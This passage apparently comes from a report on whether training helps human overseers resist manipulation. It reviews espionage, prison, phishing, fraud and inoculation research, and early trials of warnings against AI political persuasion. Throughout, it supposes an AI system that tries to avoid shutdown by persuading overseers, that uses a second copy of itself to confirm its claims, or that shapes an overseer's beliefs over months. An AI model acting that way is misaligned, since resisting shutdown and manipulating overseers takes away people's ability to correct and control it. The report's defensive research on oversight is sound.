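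The Cuban government then publicised its success. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim* reported that state television began a series on 6 July that named dozens of American diplomats as CIA agents, and that later programmes presented the double agents themselves. One had served for 21 years and the others for an average of 15, according to Green Left's *How the CIA burned its fingers*, which is sympathetic to the Cuban side. Cuba had reason to exaggerate, but the American accounts also describe a long and extensive deception.

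The CIA's officers were trained to handle agents and had every reason to look for double agents. They may have failed because they underestimated the Cubans. Spyscape quotes Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst, as writing that Americans had viewed the Cubans as "bush-league amateurs" until 1987. Aspillaga said that the Cubans had cultivated this impression so that they could work undisturbed. Teaching people how a clever manipulator behaves does little to protect them from one who seems too clumsy to be a threat.

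Comparing one agent's reports with another's could not work well as a check when both answered to the Cuban government, because Havana might have coordinated the reports. An overseer who asks a second copy of an AI system to confirm what the first one said may face the same problem. The two copies could share a goal or a fault, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

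The case shows that a persistent opponent can deceive trained, experienced and suspicious people for decades, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The public learned of the Cuban double agents because someone defected and the Cuban government boasted about them. If a CIA officer elsewhere had exposed a false recruit in the first month, the agency would probably have kept it secret, to protect its methods or to use the recruit against the service that sent him. A count based on published cases therefore omits many cases in which officers caught the deception, along with any deceptions that nobody has discovered.

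The proportion within Cuba is also hard to interpret. Officers would have dropped any doubles they detected, so the agents still in place in 1987 were those who had passed every check. One Cuban service ran all four dozen doubles against one American agency with the same blind spot, so they were not four dozen independent failures of training.

The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* describes a second case, drawing on an article by Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA historian. All the agents the CIA had recruited in East Germany also turned out to be working for the state security ministry, which makes it harder to blame bad luck in one country. But neither case includes untrained officers for comparison, so we can't tell from them how much the training helped.

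### Small favours in prison

Prison officers work all day with people they control, who may want to manipulate them. *The Society of Captives* (1958), by the sociologist Gresham Sykes, describes one way this can happen. Officers need prisoners' cooperation to keep a wing running smoothly, and they may get it by overlooking minor offences. A prisoner can later threaten to report the favour. An overseer who needs an AI system's output to meet a deadline has a similar reason to overlook a small irregularity.

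American prison staff call the gradual version "downing a duck", where the duck is an employee prisoners have picked out as easy to manipulate. An account in Corrections1, a trade publication for prison staff, describes prisoners who watch employees closely, learn their personalities and work on their weak points. Another writer for Corrections1 recalls a prisoner who often stopped by the office to talk about sport and music, rubbing his chin as he listened. Weeks later he rubbed his chin again as he asked for a small favour, and the writer felt more at ease. The writer believes the gesture had become a signal of trust. That is one person's interpretation of a memory, but weeks of pleasant conversation could easily have made the request harder to refuse even without the gesture.

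Small favours can end up helping prisoners escape, as happened in 2015 at the Clinton prison in New York State, an example the trainer Gary Cornelius uses in *Resisting inmate manipulation*. An experienced officer had accepted paintings from one of the two prisoners who escaped and done him favours in return. He eventually delivered a package of frozen meat without searching it. He did not know that a civilian employee had hidden hacksaw blades inside, and had apparently never decided to help anyone escape.

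Frow-Jones (2024), in *Prison Staff Wrongdoing*, surveyed and interviewed staff in two English and Welsh prisons, and distinguished predatory and disillusioned staff offenders from unintentional ones. A lesson on how favours turn into obligations could help staff who drift into misconduct, but it would teach little to someone who smuggles phones for money and already understands the arrangement.

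Prisons train staff to resist manipulation, though often briefly. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that only "a small part" of officers' initial course dealt with manipulation and boundaries. US federal standards on sexual abuse in prisons require training for every employee who has contact with prisoners, including how to avoid inappropriate relationships. Prisons must document, by signature or electronically, that employees understood the training. A signature is good evidence of attendance, but not of how an employee will respond when a prisoner they like asks for a favour.

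Worley, Tewksbury and Frantzen (2010) interviewed 32 prisoners who had formed improper relationships with staff. They noted that officers learn in training to keep a professional distance, but some still let skilled manipulators compromise them. As with the Cuban agents, the sample includes only manipulators who succeeded, so the study can't show how many officers the training protected.

Other research is scarce. *Professional boundary violations in prisons* (Kelly and Potter, 2023) reviewed the literature from 2001 to 2022, and Frow-Jones reports that only 20 peer-reviewed articles in English met the review's criteria.

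The largest recent attempt to evaluate such training was in England and Wales. In 2019 the government announced £100 million for prison security, which paid for scanners, gate searches and training to help staff resist corruption. For the *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Process evaluation report*, Kerr, Sharrock and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff in 20 prisons, and 530 volunteers responded. Of these, 39 per cent said they had been invited to a corruption awareness session. Among the 165 who rated a session, 71 per cent found it very or extremely useful.

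These figures measure attendance and satisfaction. In the survey, about 280 staff, 62 per cent of those who answered, also agreed that they understood better than two years earlier how to protect themselves from corruption. Only 165 staff rated a session, so at least 110 of the 280 did not, and the sessions are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. Ramzan, Harries and colleagues (2024), in *Security Investment Programme (SIP) Overview and Outcome Study*, note that staff would have learned something from experience anyway.

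The programme reached so many prisons that the evaluators had no similar prisons without it for comparison. Reports about staff in the prison intelligence system increased, but that could mean more corruption or a greater willingness to report it. The reports also covered conflicts of interest and breaches of professional standards. The evaluation therefore does not show whether the training led any officer to refuse a bribe or a favour.

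The training was voluntary, and prisons short of staff could not always release people to attend. Much of what staff had learned was also lost when they left the job. By March 2023, 42 per cent of operational support staff, who often run the gate, had been in the job for less than two years, up from 27 per cent three years earlier.

The scanners and searches also affected how much prisoners pressured staff. Some employees thought that thorough searches at the gate protected them, because a prisoner gains little by pressuring someone who can't get a phone past the scanner. Others thought the pressure had grown, and the prison service's own intelligence analysts reported that smuggling by staff pays better when other routes are closed. An AI company could face the same problem if its technical controls leave persuading an overseer as the only way to avoid shutdown, because a system trying to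 avoid shutdown would then have more reason to try persuasion.

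## How long does the protection last?

An overseer might face a manipulative system months or years after training. Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes or days of the training, and few trials against AI persuaders have included delayed tests so far. Researchers who test people later often report that an effect "lasted" until it stopped being statistically significant. That date depends on the sample size as well as on how much people forgot, so the share of the initial effect that remains is more informative.

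### Fading within a month

In five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues measured how quickly inoculation wears off (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025). They preregistered all five, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The training was a written message, the game *Bad News* or a short video. Tests took place immediately or after about 10 or 30 days. Some participants also received a booster, a later and usually shorter repeat of the training meant to restore a fading effect.

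The written message defended the scientific consensus that humans are causing climate change. On the same day or later, participants saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagreed, and then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. Compared with a control group that had sorted words, the message had an effect of d = 0.74 on the same day, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect fell by nearly half in about a week, but more than a third of it remained after a month. Among people who reread the message around day 8, the effect at 29 days was 0.48, which was not statistically significantly larger than the effect of reading it once.

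This outcome is close to a memory test, because the training included the consensus and people then had to state it. An overseer who remembers a fact from a course may still struggle with an argument about what to do.

The effect of *Bad News* faded faster, from 0.78 on the day of play to 0.24 after nine days, and was no longer significant by then. After 29 days there was no clear effect, even among people who had played a new five-minute chapter as a booster. But the groups averaged 135 people instead of the planned 220, so the experiment could have been too small to detect a small lasting benefit. It also measured only how people rated manipulative posts, so the decline may reflect a loss of suspicion as much as a loss of discernment.

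The results for the video, a 30-second lesson on emotional language, seem to conflict. According to the paper's abstract, both text and video can work for a month, but according to its discussion section, the video's effect stops being significant within two weeks unless people receive a booster. The one-month figure comes from the last experiment, where the effect was 0.30 on the day and 0.23 after 29 days. Everyone in that experiment had also judged a set of posts straight after the video, and Maertens and colleagues think this test acted as a booster.

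### Tests that act as training

Trying to remember something strengthens the memory of it. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a short passage and then either read it again or tried to recall it. A week later, those who had tried to recall it remembered 56 per cent of the passage, compared with 42 per cent for those who had reread it.

Repeated testing can also prolong the effect of training. In 2021 Maertens, Roozenbeek, Basol and van der Linden published three longitudinal experiments on the game *Bad News*. According to *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, the game's effect remained detectable for up to 13 weeks if players received regular reminders or boosters. The repeated tests had served as reminders, because each one had players judge more manipulative posts and so gave them a reason to recall the lesson. Without repeated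 testing, the effect faded within two months.

A control group doesn't remove this problem, because its members take the same tests but have no lesson to recall, so the tests do little for them. The difference between the groups after 13 weeks therefore combines the effects of the game and the tests, and a company that used the game once without testing anyone should expect a smaller effect. Researchers can avoid the problem by testing different people at each delay, as Maertens and colleagues did in the first three of their 2025 experiments. The evidence that a single test preserved the video's effect is weaker because it comes from comparing separate experiments with different participants.

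*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers 12 months of phishing simulations with more than 1,300 employees, in which anyone who fell for a message had to complete a training session. Because people in programmes like this receive continual reminders, the results can't show how long the effect of one lesson would last.

A difference between trained and untrained people can also persist at follow-up because the training did not cause it. The 19-second Instagram advertisement, whose apparent effect was as large after five months as at the start, may be an example. If the users who watched it were already more attentive, that advantage would not fade.

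### Memory or motivation?

McGuire thought that a threat to a belief motivates people to defend it. If so, protection might fade because people lose that motivation. Or they might stay motivated but forget what they learned. Maertens and colleagues favour a combination, in which motivation helps people learn the lesson and memory largely determines how long it protects them.

Across their experiments, people who remembered more of the training resisted misinformation better. Boosters improved scores on a memory quiz without making people more motivated. In the last experiment, the researchers tried to separate the effects of memory and motivation by showing different booster videos about nine days after the original. One warned of the threat with emotional music but explained nothing, while another explained the technique again without the warning. The table shows the effect on people's ability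 to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones at 29 days, compared with people who had no training.

| Booster video | Effect at 29 days (d) | Extra points on the memory quiz |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | – |
| Threat only | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Explanation only | 0.44 | 0.54 |

The explanation alone did best, which supports the memory account. But people who rewatched the original video judged posts hardly any better than people who had no booster, even though rewatching improved memory at least as much as the explanation did. Remembering the content therefore can't fully account for the protection.

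The evidence against motivation is also weaker than it looks, because the threat video barely changed how motivated people said they were. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a booster that did motivate them would achieve. The link between memory and resistance may also exist because attentive people both remember more and judge posts better. About 60 per cent of participants did not complete the experiment, and those who came back for every session were probably more conscientious than most.

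For a company choosing a refresher for overseers, repeating how a tactic works seems more promising than repeating that the danger is serious.

### Phishing lessons after weeks and months

PhishGuru, an early embedded training system, produced one of the most favourable results against phishing. *Results from “Help Us Protect the Carnegie Mellon Community from Identity Theft”* (Blair, Cranor and Kumaraguru, 2009) describes a trial in which 515 volunteers at Carnegie Mellon University received seven simulated phishing messages over 28 days. Of these, 343 saw a short cartoon lesson if they clicked on certain messages, and the other 172, the control group, never saw it. On the first day, 48 per cent of the training group and 52 per cent of the control group clicked. On day 28, the figures were 25 and 44 per cent.

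The 20-point gap after four weeks is far larger than any in the San Diego trial. But the volunteers had signed up for a study about identity theft, and anyone who saw the lesson also learned that fake messages were circulating, with more arriving within days. As in the six-week Swiss trial, the result may be due as much to people staying on guard as to their remembering the lesson.

Some volunteers received a second lesson on day 14. Among people who had clicked on both day 0 and day 14, those with two lessons clicked less on days 16 and 21 than those with one. This supports booster lessons, although those results came only two and seven days after the second lesson. Some of PhishGuru's developers founded a company to sell it.

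The trial also included genuine emails. On day 28, 39 per cent of the control group clicked the link in one of these, compared with 32 per cent of those assigned one lesson and 35 per cent of those assigned two. Blair and colleagues found no significant difference, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate increase in suspicion.

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) ran a much longer follow-up, *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, at a German public office for surveying and land records with about 2,200 employees. All staff had to attend a three- to four-hour in-person tutorial on phishing, passwords and general security. The researchers tested 409 volunteers from the staff, using separate groups for most of the delays. Each person sorted 20 email screenshots, half of them phishing. Discernment (d') rose from 1.11 before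 the tutorial to 2.13 straight after it. It was 1.60 after four months, 1.45 after six and 1.39 after eight.

Staff in the study by Reinheimer and colleagues seem to have lost about half of the improvement in the first four months and perhaps little after that. The improvement was significant at four months but not at six, so the researchers recommended a reminder after half a year. This doesn't show that the protection ran out between those dates. Each group had about 35 people, so the small drop from four to six months could easily be chance. A group that had received no reminder scored 1.55 after a full year, higher than the groups at six and eight months. Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues later tested people at five months and still found a significant improvement (*Phishing awareness and education*).

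At six months, other employees received one of four reminders immediately before the test. Their average d' was between 1.56 and 1.80, compared with 1.45 for people without a reminder. The two reminders with the highest scores were a video and a pair of interactive example emails, and the one with the lowest was a shortened text. The interactive examples also shifted response bias (c) from 0.12 before the tutorial to −0.43, so staff had become more likely to call any email phishing.

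The office decided to send everyone the video and the interactive examples every six months, because people who had seen them still did better after a year than staff had before the tutorial. That comparison combines the benefit of the reminder with any lasting benefit of the tutorial. Comparing them with people who had only the tutorial is fairer and gives a weaker result. Among everyone tested at 12 months, d' was 1.73 with the video, 1.69 with the interactive examples, 1.54 with the full text and 1.55 with no reminder. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, so it remains unclear whether a reminder still helps six months later.

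All of these scores come from an announced test, so they don't show how long staff behaved differently at work.

### Fraud warnings after six months

An experiment in fraud education tests reminders more clearly. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to a three-minute video, a text with the same content, or no training. The lesson covered five fraud techniques, such as promising enormous returns and inventing a deadline. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent schemes and one legitimate one.

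| | No training | Text | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent schemes | 5.41 | 3.03 | 3.21 |
| Legitimate scheme | 5.14 | 4.51 | 4.80 |

The lesson reduced interest in the fraudulent schemes by more than two points and in the legitimate one by much less, so people became more discerning and slightly more cautious. Six months later, 90 per cent of them took part again. Those who had received only the original lesson resisted the fraudulent schemes no better than the control group.

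Half of the trained participants were assigned a reminder after three months, in whichever format they had not yet seen. At six months this group was still significantly less willing to invest in fraudulent schemes, and no less willing to invest in legitimate ones. They were also nine percentage points more likely than the control group to answer all five questions in a knowledge quiz correctly, according to the University of Southern California's Schaeffer policy research centre. In the version published in 2022, Burke and colleagues concluded that the effects persist for at least three months only if people receive a reminder.

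Everyone in this trial had judged investments and taken the quiz on the first day. If those tests worked as a booster, the benefit did not last six months. People with higher cognitive ability and financial literacy gained more. At six months, less financially literate people who had received only the text expected fewer losses from fraudulent schemes than untrained people did.

Stated interest in an investment and the sorting of screenshots don't show how people behave under a real attack. Burke and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Susanne Scheibe and others that came somewhat closer, in which telephone warnings made past fraud victims more resistant to telemarketing schemes two to four weeks later. *Calling all fraud fighters* reports a rarer kind of trial, run with the US Postal Inspection Service, that measured responses to real attacks, the fourth rung of the ladder. It randomised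 2,253 people who had already fallen for mail fraud and recorded whether they responded to further scams over four months. A mailed campaign that encouraged them to resist and report fraud reduced how often they were caught again. But the result is a total for all four months, so it doesn't show whether people were still protected in the last month.

The table summarizes these results. The percentages compare the effect after the delay with the effect immediately after training or, for the German tutorial, the gain over the pre-tutorial score.

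| Study and training | Delay | Outcome measured | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maertens and colleagues, climate text | 8 days | Estimate of scientific agreement | 52% |
| Same text | 29 days | Same | 38%; 64% with a booster |
| Same paper, *Bad News* | 9 days | Ratings of manipulative posts | 31%, not significant |
| Same paper, video and early test | 29 days | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 78%; over 100% with the best booster |
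| Blair and colleagues, PhishGuru | 28 days | Clicks on simulated phishing | Effect still present, with a 20-point gap |
| Reinheimer and colleagues, tutorial | 4 months | Sorting emails (d') | 48% |
| Same tutorial | 8 months | Same | 27%, not significant |
| Same tutorial | 12 months | Same | 43%, not significant |
| Burke and colleagues, fraud lesson | 6 months | Interest in fraudulent schemes | None detected; some with a reminder |
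| *Calling all fraud fighters*, mailed campaign | Over 4 months | Responses to real scams | Effect present over the whole period |

Several of the percentages are imprecise. The true effect of the climate text at 29 days, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from an eighth to nearly two-thirds of the initial estimate.

### How often to repeat the training

A simple calculation shows why the interval between sessions matters. As an illustration, suppose that the effect of training halves every four weeks and that each booster restores it completely. If h is the time it takes to halve and T is the time between sessions, the average effect over the interval, as a share of the initial effect, is

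- Average = h ÷ (T × ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−T/h))

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. With h = 4 weeks, the results are as follows.

| Time between sessions | Average effect | Effect just before the next session |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks (monthly) | 72% | 50% |
| 12 weeks (quarterly) | 42% | 12.5% |
| 52 weeks (yearly) | 11% | 0.01% |

If training initially stopped five people in every hundred from clicking on a phishing message, it would stop an average of 3.6 with monthly boosters, 2.1 with quarterly ones and 0.6 with a yearly course. These averages apply to attacks that come at random times. If an attacker knows the training timetable and can wait, the last column matters more.

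Real forgetting may not follow this curve, which assumes that people lose the same proportion of what remains in every period. The effect of the climate text fell by nearly half in 8 days. At that rate, only about 9 per cent would have been left after 29 days, but 38 per cent was. The German results also fell quickly and then levelled off. Drawing straight lines between those measurements gives an average of about 48 per cent over the year, more than four times the figure for a yearly course in the illustration. This rough estimate suggests that a long tutorial in person may need repeating less often than a 30-second video.

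Boosters may also work better or worse than the calculation assumes. Maertens and colleagues suggest that forgetting could slow after enough repetitions, as it does with other learned material. But the booster for *Bad News* did not restore a clear effect, and staff may stop giving each repetition the time and attention it takes.

### A decision that may come only once

An overseer might make only one serious decision about shutting down a system in an entire career, and it might come years after the relevant training. None of these studies followed people for more than about a year. Forgetting is only part of the problem, because people looking for something rare tend to miss it even when they know what it looks like.

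In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task modelled on screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found a similar pattern with email in 2018. Each of their participants handled 300 messages, and attacks succeeded significantly more often when they made up 1 per cent of the messages than when they were more common.

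Wolfe's group later attributed the misses mainly to response bias. When threats are rare, people demand more evidence before they raise an alarm. A trained overseer who has read a thousand honest reports may therefore fail to flag a manipulative one, even if they still know every tactic. Half of the emails in the German test were phishing, so it would not have detected this effect, and staff would probably miss more phishing in an ordinary inbox.

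In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the misses by adding short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Airports use a related method, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto scans of real bags. Simulated manipulation attempts could also reduce overseers' misses by giving them practice in recalling the lesson and a reason to expect an attack.

These experiments involved hundreds of quick judgements in a session, while a decision to shut down a system may take days and have everyone's full attention. If the company knows such a decision is coming, it can repeat the training just beforehand, and years of forgetting would matter much less. But a refresher then comes too late if the system has spent the previous six months shaping what the overseer believes about it, while the overseer was doing routine work and had no particular reason to be on guard.

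## Does protection extend to tactics that were not in the training?

An overseer may remember a lesson perfectly and still meet an approach that the lesson did not cover. Researchers use the word transfer for protection against tactics, topics or channels that the training left out. Suppose a company's written course teaches overseers to answer the argument that two earlier false alarms make a third alarm harmless. A system trying to avoid shutdown could depart from the course in four ways:

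- **A new argument on the same topic.** The system argues that a restart would destroy two days of work.
- **A new topic with the same technique.** It points to a run of harmless events to justify wider access to the company's servers.
- **A new technique.** It leaves the alarms aside and appeals to the overseer's sympathy.
- **A new channel.** It makes the familiar argument aloud, in a long conversation.

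### New arguments against the same belief

McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared attacks that repeated objections students had already seen refuted with attacks that raised new ones. The 168 students read about four health truisms, such as that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. For this truism, one message refuted the objections that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The attack then either developed those two objections or raised two new ones, that check-ups encourage hypochondria and lead people with symptoms to wait for their next appointment. For other truisms, students read a supportive message giving two reasons for the belief, or both kinds of message. In the conditions below, the attack came straight after these messages. Without any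 attack, belief averaged 12.44 on the 15-point scale.

| Preparation | Belief after an attack with refuted objections | Belief after an attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supportive message | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone prevented almost nine-tenths of the loss when the attack repeated the refuted objections, but practically none when it raised new ones. Reading both messages prevented about half of the loss from new objections. However, people who read both had read twice as much, and nobody read two refutations, so the benefit may have come from the amount of material rather than its kind.

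Two earlier experiments had found that refutation alone did protect against new arguments. McGuire ran one of them with Papageorgis, and they predicted a "generalized immunization effect" in the abstract, which the University of Florida's *Inoculation and prebunking* quotes. Those experiments left two days or a week between the lesson and the attack. McGuire suggested that a refutation prompts people to look for reasons to hold their belief, and that this takes time because they have never had to defend it. Protection against new arguments would then grow for a while before it faded, and a supportive message would save people the search. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between separate experiments, which may have differed in more than the delay.

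If McGuire was right, a course for overseers should teach both the reasons for human control and answers to the objections the company expects. The company would be wrong to judge the course by how convinced staff say they are at the end. Before any attack, belief averaged 13.48 after the supportive message and 11.30 after the refutation, yet the supportive message alone gave no significant protection. McGuire warned against applying his results to attacks by friends or by an authority figure in the room, since his students had only read texts.

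Later researchers called protection against arguments that the training had not refuted "umbrella protection". In their 2010 meta-analysis, Banas and Rains found that inoculation protected people against both refuted and new arguments, with no significant difference between the two. A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one, so this result does not show that the two kinds of protection are equal. Suppose the estimated advantage for refuted arguments were 0.1 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.3. The difference would not be significant, because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes 0.2, which is nearly half of the average inoculation effect of 0.43 that Banas and Rains found. To show that protection is practically equal, researchers would have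 to decide beforehand how large a difference matters and then rule out one of that size.

### New topics

Inoculation on one issue may also protect attitudes on a related issue that the message never mentioned, an effect researchers call cross-protection. Parker, Rains and Ivanov (2016), in *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation*, randomly assigned 118 people to read an inoculation message on one topic or to a control group, then attacked their attitudes on three related topics. On two of the three, inoculated people changed their minds less than the control group. They also felt more threatened and argued back more in their minds, and the arguing back seemed to account for most of the protection. In an earlier experiment with 120 young adults, an inoculation message about unprotected sex also increased resistance to pressure to binge drink.

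The lack of an effect on the third topic is only weak evidence that the protection stopped there. With two groups of 59, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.52 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect inoculation usually has even on the topic it covers. The effects on the other two topics are also limited evidence of broader protection, because all three topics were close to the original. A lesson on why people may switch a system off might help an overseer who hears arguments against restricting the system's access. There is less reason to expect it to help in a dispute over whether the system's test results are genuine.

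Training in manipulation techniques is meant to work across topics, and in some of the experiments described earlier it did. Students whom Sagarin and colleagues taught about fake authorities applied the lesson to advertisements they had not seen before. Lewandowsky and Yesilada's training video never mentioned Islam, yet people who watched it agreed slightly less with extremist videos on the subject. That effect, about 0.2 standard deviations, is probably the best available estimate of how much training in techniques changes belief on a topic it didn't cover, though participants saw the extremist videos within minutes of the training.

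### New techniques

Few experiments, if any, have taught people one set of techniques and tested them on another. *Bad News* players usually judge posts that use the techniques from the game, and Burke and colleagues tested their fraud lesson on the kinds of schemes it described. These results don't show whether the training would protect people against other techniques.

Researchers could easily mistake greater suspicion for transfer in such an experiment. The imaginary course A in the discussion of discernment, which only lowered the overseer's threshold, would seem to protect against every technique. Including honest messages is therefore even more important when testing transfer than when testing techniques covered in the training.

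The indirect evidence is discouraging. Morgan and colleagues used a photograph and leading questions to mislead many Navy trainees, whose course on withstanding interrogation apparently did not cover these techniques. At the San Diego hospital, staff who had resisted one phishing message were hardly more likely to resist the next. Neither study compared trained and untrained people on a technique deliberately left out of the training, so the question remains open.

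### New channels

Most workplace training against social engineering deals with email, which people can leave unanswered while they think. Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson note that a live telephone conversation pressures people to respond quickly. They warned 186 university participants to expect a scam call within three months, then called them with one of 27 scripts. Many fell for it anyway. Everyone had to be warned to give informed consent, so the study can't show how many more would have fallen for the scam without the warning.

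Two Dutch experiments did include people without a warning. In the first, *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015), 31 people acting as offenders visited 118 employees in their offices and followed a script to ask for their office keys. A random half of the employees had received information about the dangers of social engineering, how to recognise it and how to respond. Of those, 37.0 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others. By a rough calculation, the true reduction is between 8 and 43 percentage points. Even 8 points is several times the average benefit in San Diego. Half of the visitors also invoked authority, which made no significant difference.

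In the second experiment, reported in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues (2016) had four students telephone 48 researchers at the University of Twente. The caller claimed that the researcher's computer was sending spam, mentioned having already helped three people with the same problem that morning, and asked the researcher to download and run a program. Some departments had received a warning one week earlier and others two weeks earlier. The warning consisted of an emailed leaflet on how scammers operate, how to detect them and what to do, and a card holder printed with "Beware of scams. Verify all requests. Report all incidents."

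Bullée (2017), in *Experimental social engineering*, later reported both experiments with larger samples, along with a phishing experiment.

| Request | People in the experiment | Complied without a warning | Complied after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over office keys, 2015 paper | 118 | 62.5% | 37.0% |
| Same, 2017 thesis | 162 | 58.6% | 37.0% |
| Run a program after a call, 2016 paper | 48 | 46.2% | 9.1% after one week; 54.5% after two |
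| Same, 2017 thesis | 92 | 40.0% | 17.2% |
| Give personal details by email, 2017 thesis | 593 | 19.3% for a generic message; 28.9% for a personalised one | – |

The telephone result is based on very few people. One of 11 complied a week after the warning and six of 11 after two weeks, compared with 12 of 26 in the control group, so the protection appeared to vanish between the first and second weeks. An exact test, which suits such small groups better than the paper's chi-square test, gives p-values of about 0.06 for both the benefit at one week and the later decline, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger sample in the thesis makes the initial benefit more likely to be real. In *Psychological manipulation*, an article for CREST, a British research centre on security threats, Bullée writes that the benefit disappeared after a longer delay in both experiments.

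After the call, Bullée and colleagues also moved staff who could not recall the leaflet or the card holder into the control group, which may explain why it had 26 members when an even split would have given it 16. If those who forgot were also the easiest to fool, moving them made the warning look more effective than it was. But it meant that everyone in the two-week group remembered the campaign, so forgetting it cannot explain why six of the 11 ran the program.

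These experiments show that a warning can change how people behave towards a caller or visitor, at least for a few days. They do not show that protection transfers between channels, because the telephone leaflet was about telephone scams. A proper test of transfer would be to train people on email alone and then call them. The table also cannot show which channel is the most dangerous, because asking someone to hand over a key is different from asking them to type in personal details.

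People can underestimate how readily they would comply with a manipulator, so their predictions cannot replace a test. When Bullée surveyed academic researchers in the Netherlands, none expected to install software for an unknown caller and 3 per cent expected to hand their key to a stranger. According to CREST, the actual rates without training were 40 per cent for the software and 59 per cent for the key.

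### Signs to look for and rules to follow

One likely reason for narrow transfer is that people learn surface cues, such as the misspellings in practice emails, which don't help when the next attack lacks them. Similarly, a student who has read a rebuttal to the claim that check-ups would swamp hospitals hasn't learned how to answer the claim that they encourage hypochondria.

An employee can follow a rule of action without recognising the attack. For example, the rule might be to hang up whenever a caller asks them to run a program, then ring the IT department on the number in the staff directory. This would have defeated the students in Twente whatever story they told and however friendly they sounded. False alarms also do less harm under this rule, because a genuine caller loses only a few minutes, whereas an employee who relies on suspicion may refuse a legitimate request outright.

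That argument supports teaching rules, but it doesn't show that people follow them. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to learn either cues or a checking rule, then tested both groups on new tactics. The closest is a 2017 trial by Jensen and colleagues, in which mindfulness training reduced the number of people who fell for phishing more than additional conventional training did. The mindfulness lesson taught people to pause and consider a message's context before judging it, which should apply to any message. But the conventional lesson combined cues with rules, so the trial can't separate their effects.

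Other results suggest that stating a rule is not enough. The card holders in Twente carried the rule "Verify all requests", but two weeks later more than half of those who remembered the campaign did not verify the request they received. The card did not say how to verify a request, and few people could check every request they receive. Junger, Montoya and Overink (2017), in *Priming and warnings are not effective to prevent social engineering attacks*, tested more specific measures on visitors to a Dutch shopping district. They warned some visitors against disclosing personal information and gave others cues about the dangers of cyber-attacks. Their survey then asked for an email address, nine digits of a bank account number and, from online shoppers, details of purchases. Neither measure worked. The shoppers may not have thought the warning applied to a survey.

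A rule to check any "unusual" request has the same weakness, because people must first notice that the request is unusual. In the prison cases, each favour was only slightly larger than the last, so an officer who checked only unusual requests might never have checked any. A rule that names the actions to check, such as running a program or granting access, leaves less to judgement, so it should transfer better to new tactics.

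Even a precise rule about requests does not cover manipulation that involves no request. If a system persuades an overseer that an alarm means nothing, the overseer may let it run without receiving any request that a colleague could verify. To cover that case, the rule would have to apply to the overseer's own decision, for example by requiring a check of the original records before anyone dismisses an alarm.

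## Do warnings and training reduce persuasion by AI systems?

Most of the experiments described so far tested persuasion by people or by text that people had written. Researchers have recently begun to test warnings, labels and short courses on people who talk with an AI system or read what it writes. In the most favourable trial, a warning of a few sentences roughly halved how much a conversation with a language model changed people's political attitudes, but several other warnings had no detectable effect.

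### A warning before a political conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans, reported in the preprint *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which has not yet been peer reviewed. Participants rated their attitude to a political question, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges with a language model instructed to change that attitude. A randomly chosen group first read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

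In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four attitude ratings with a choice of which of two housing charities should receive $100. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. Some participants read an extra warning that disclosed which side the model would take.

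Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in attitudes by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60 per cent). This figure is an average of 32 percentages, one for each combination of warning and topic or style of argument. The average reduction was 2.1 points on the 100-point scale, only about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which attitudes in the control groups moved on average. A quarter isn't a better estimate, because the two averages probably weight the experiments differently and the 8.4 could be anything from 0.5 to 16.3. But the 48 per cent figure is less precise than its confidence interval suggests.

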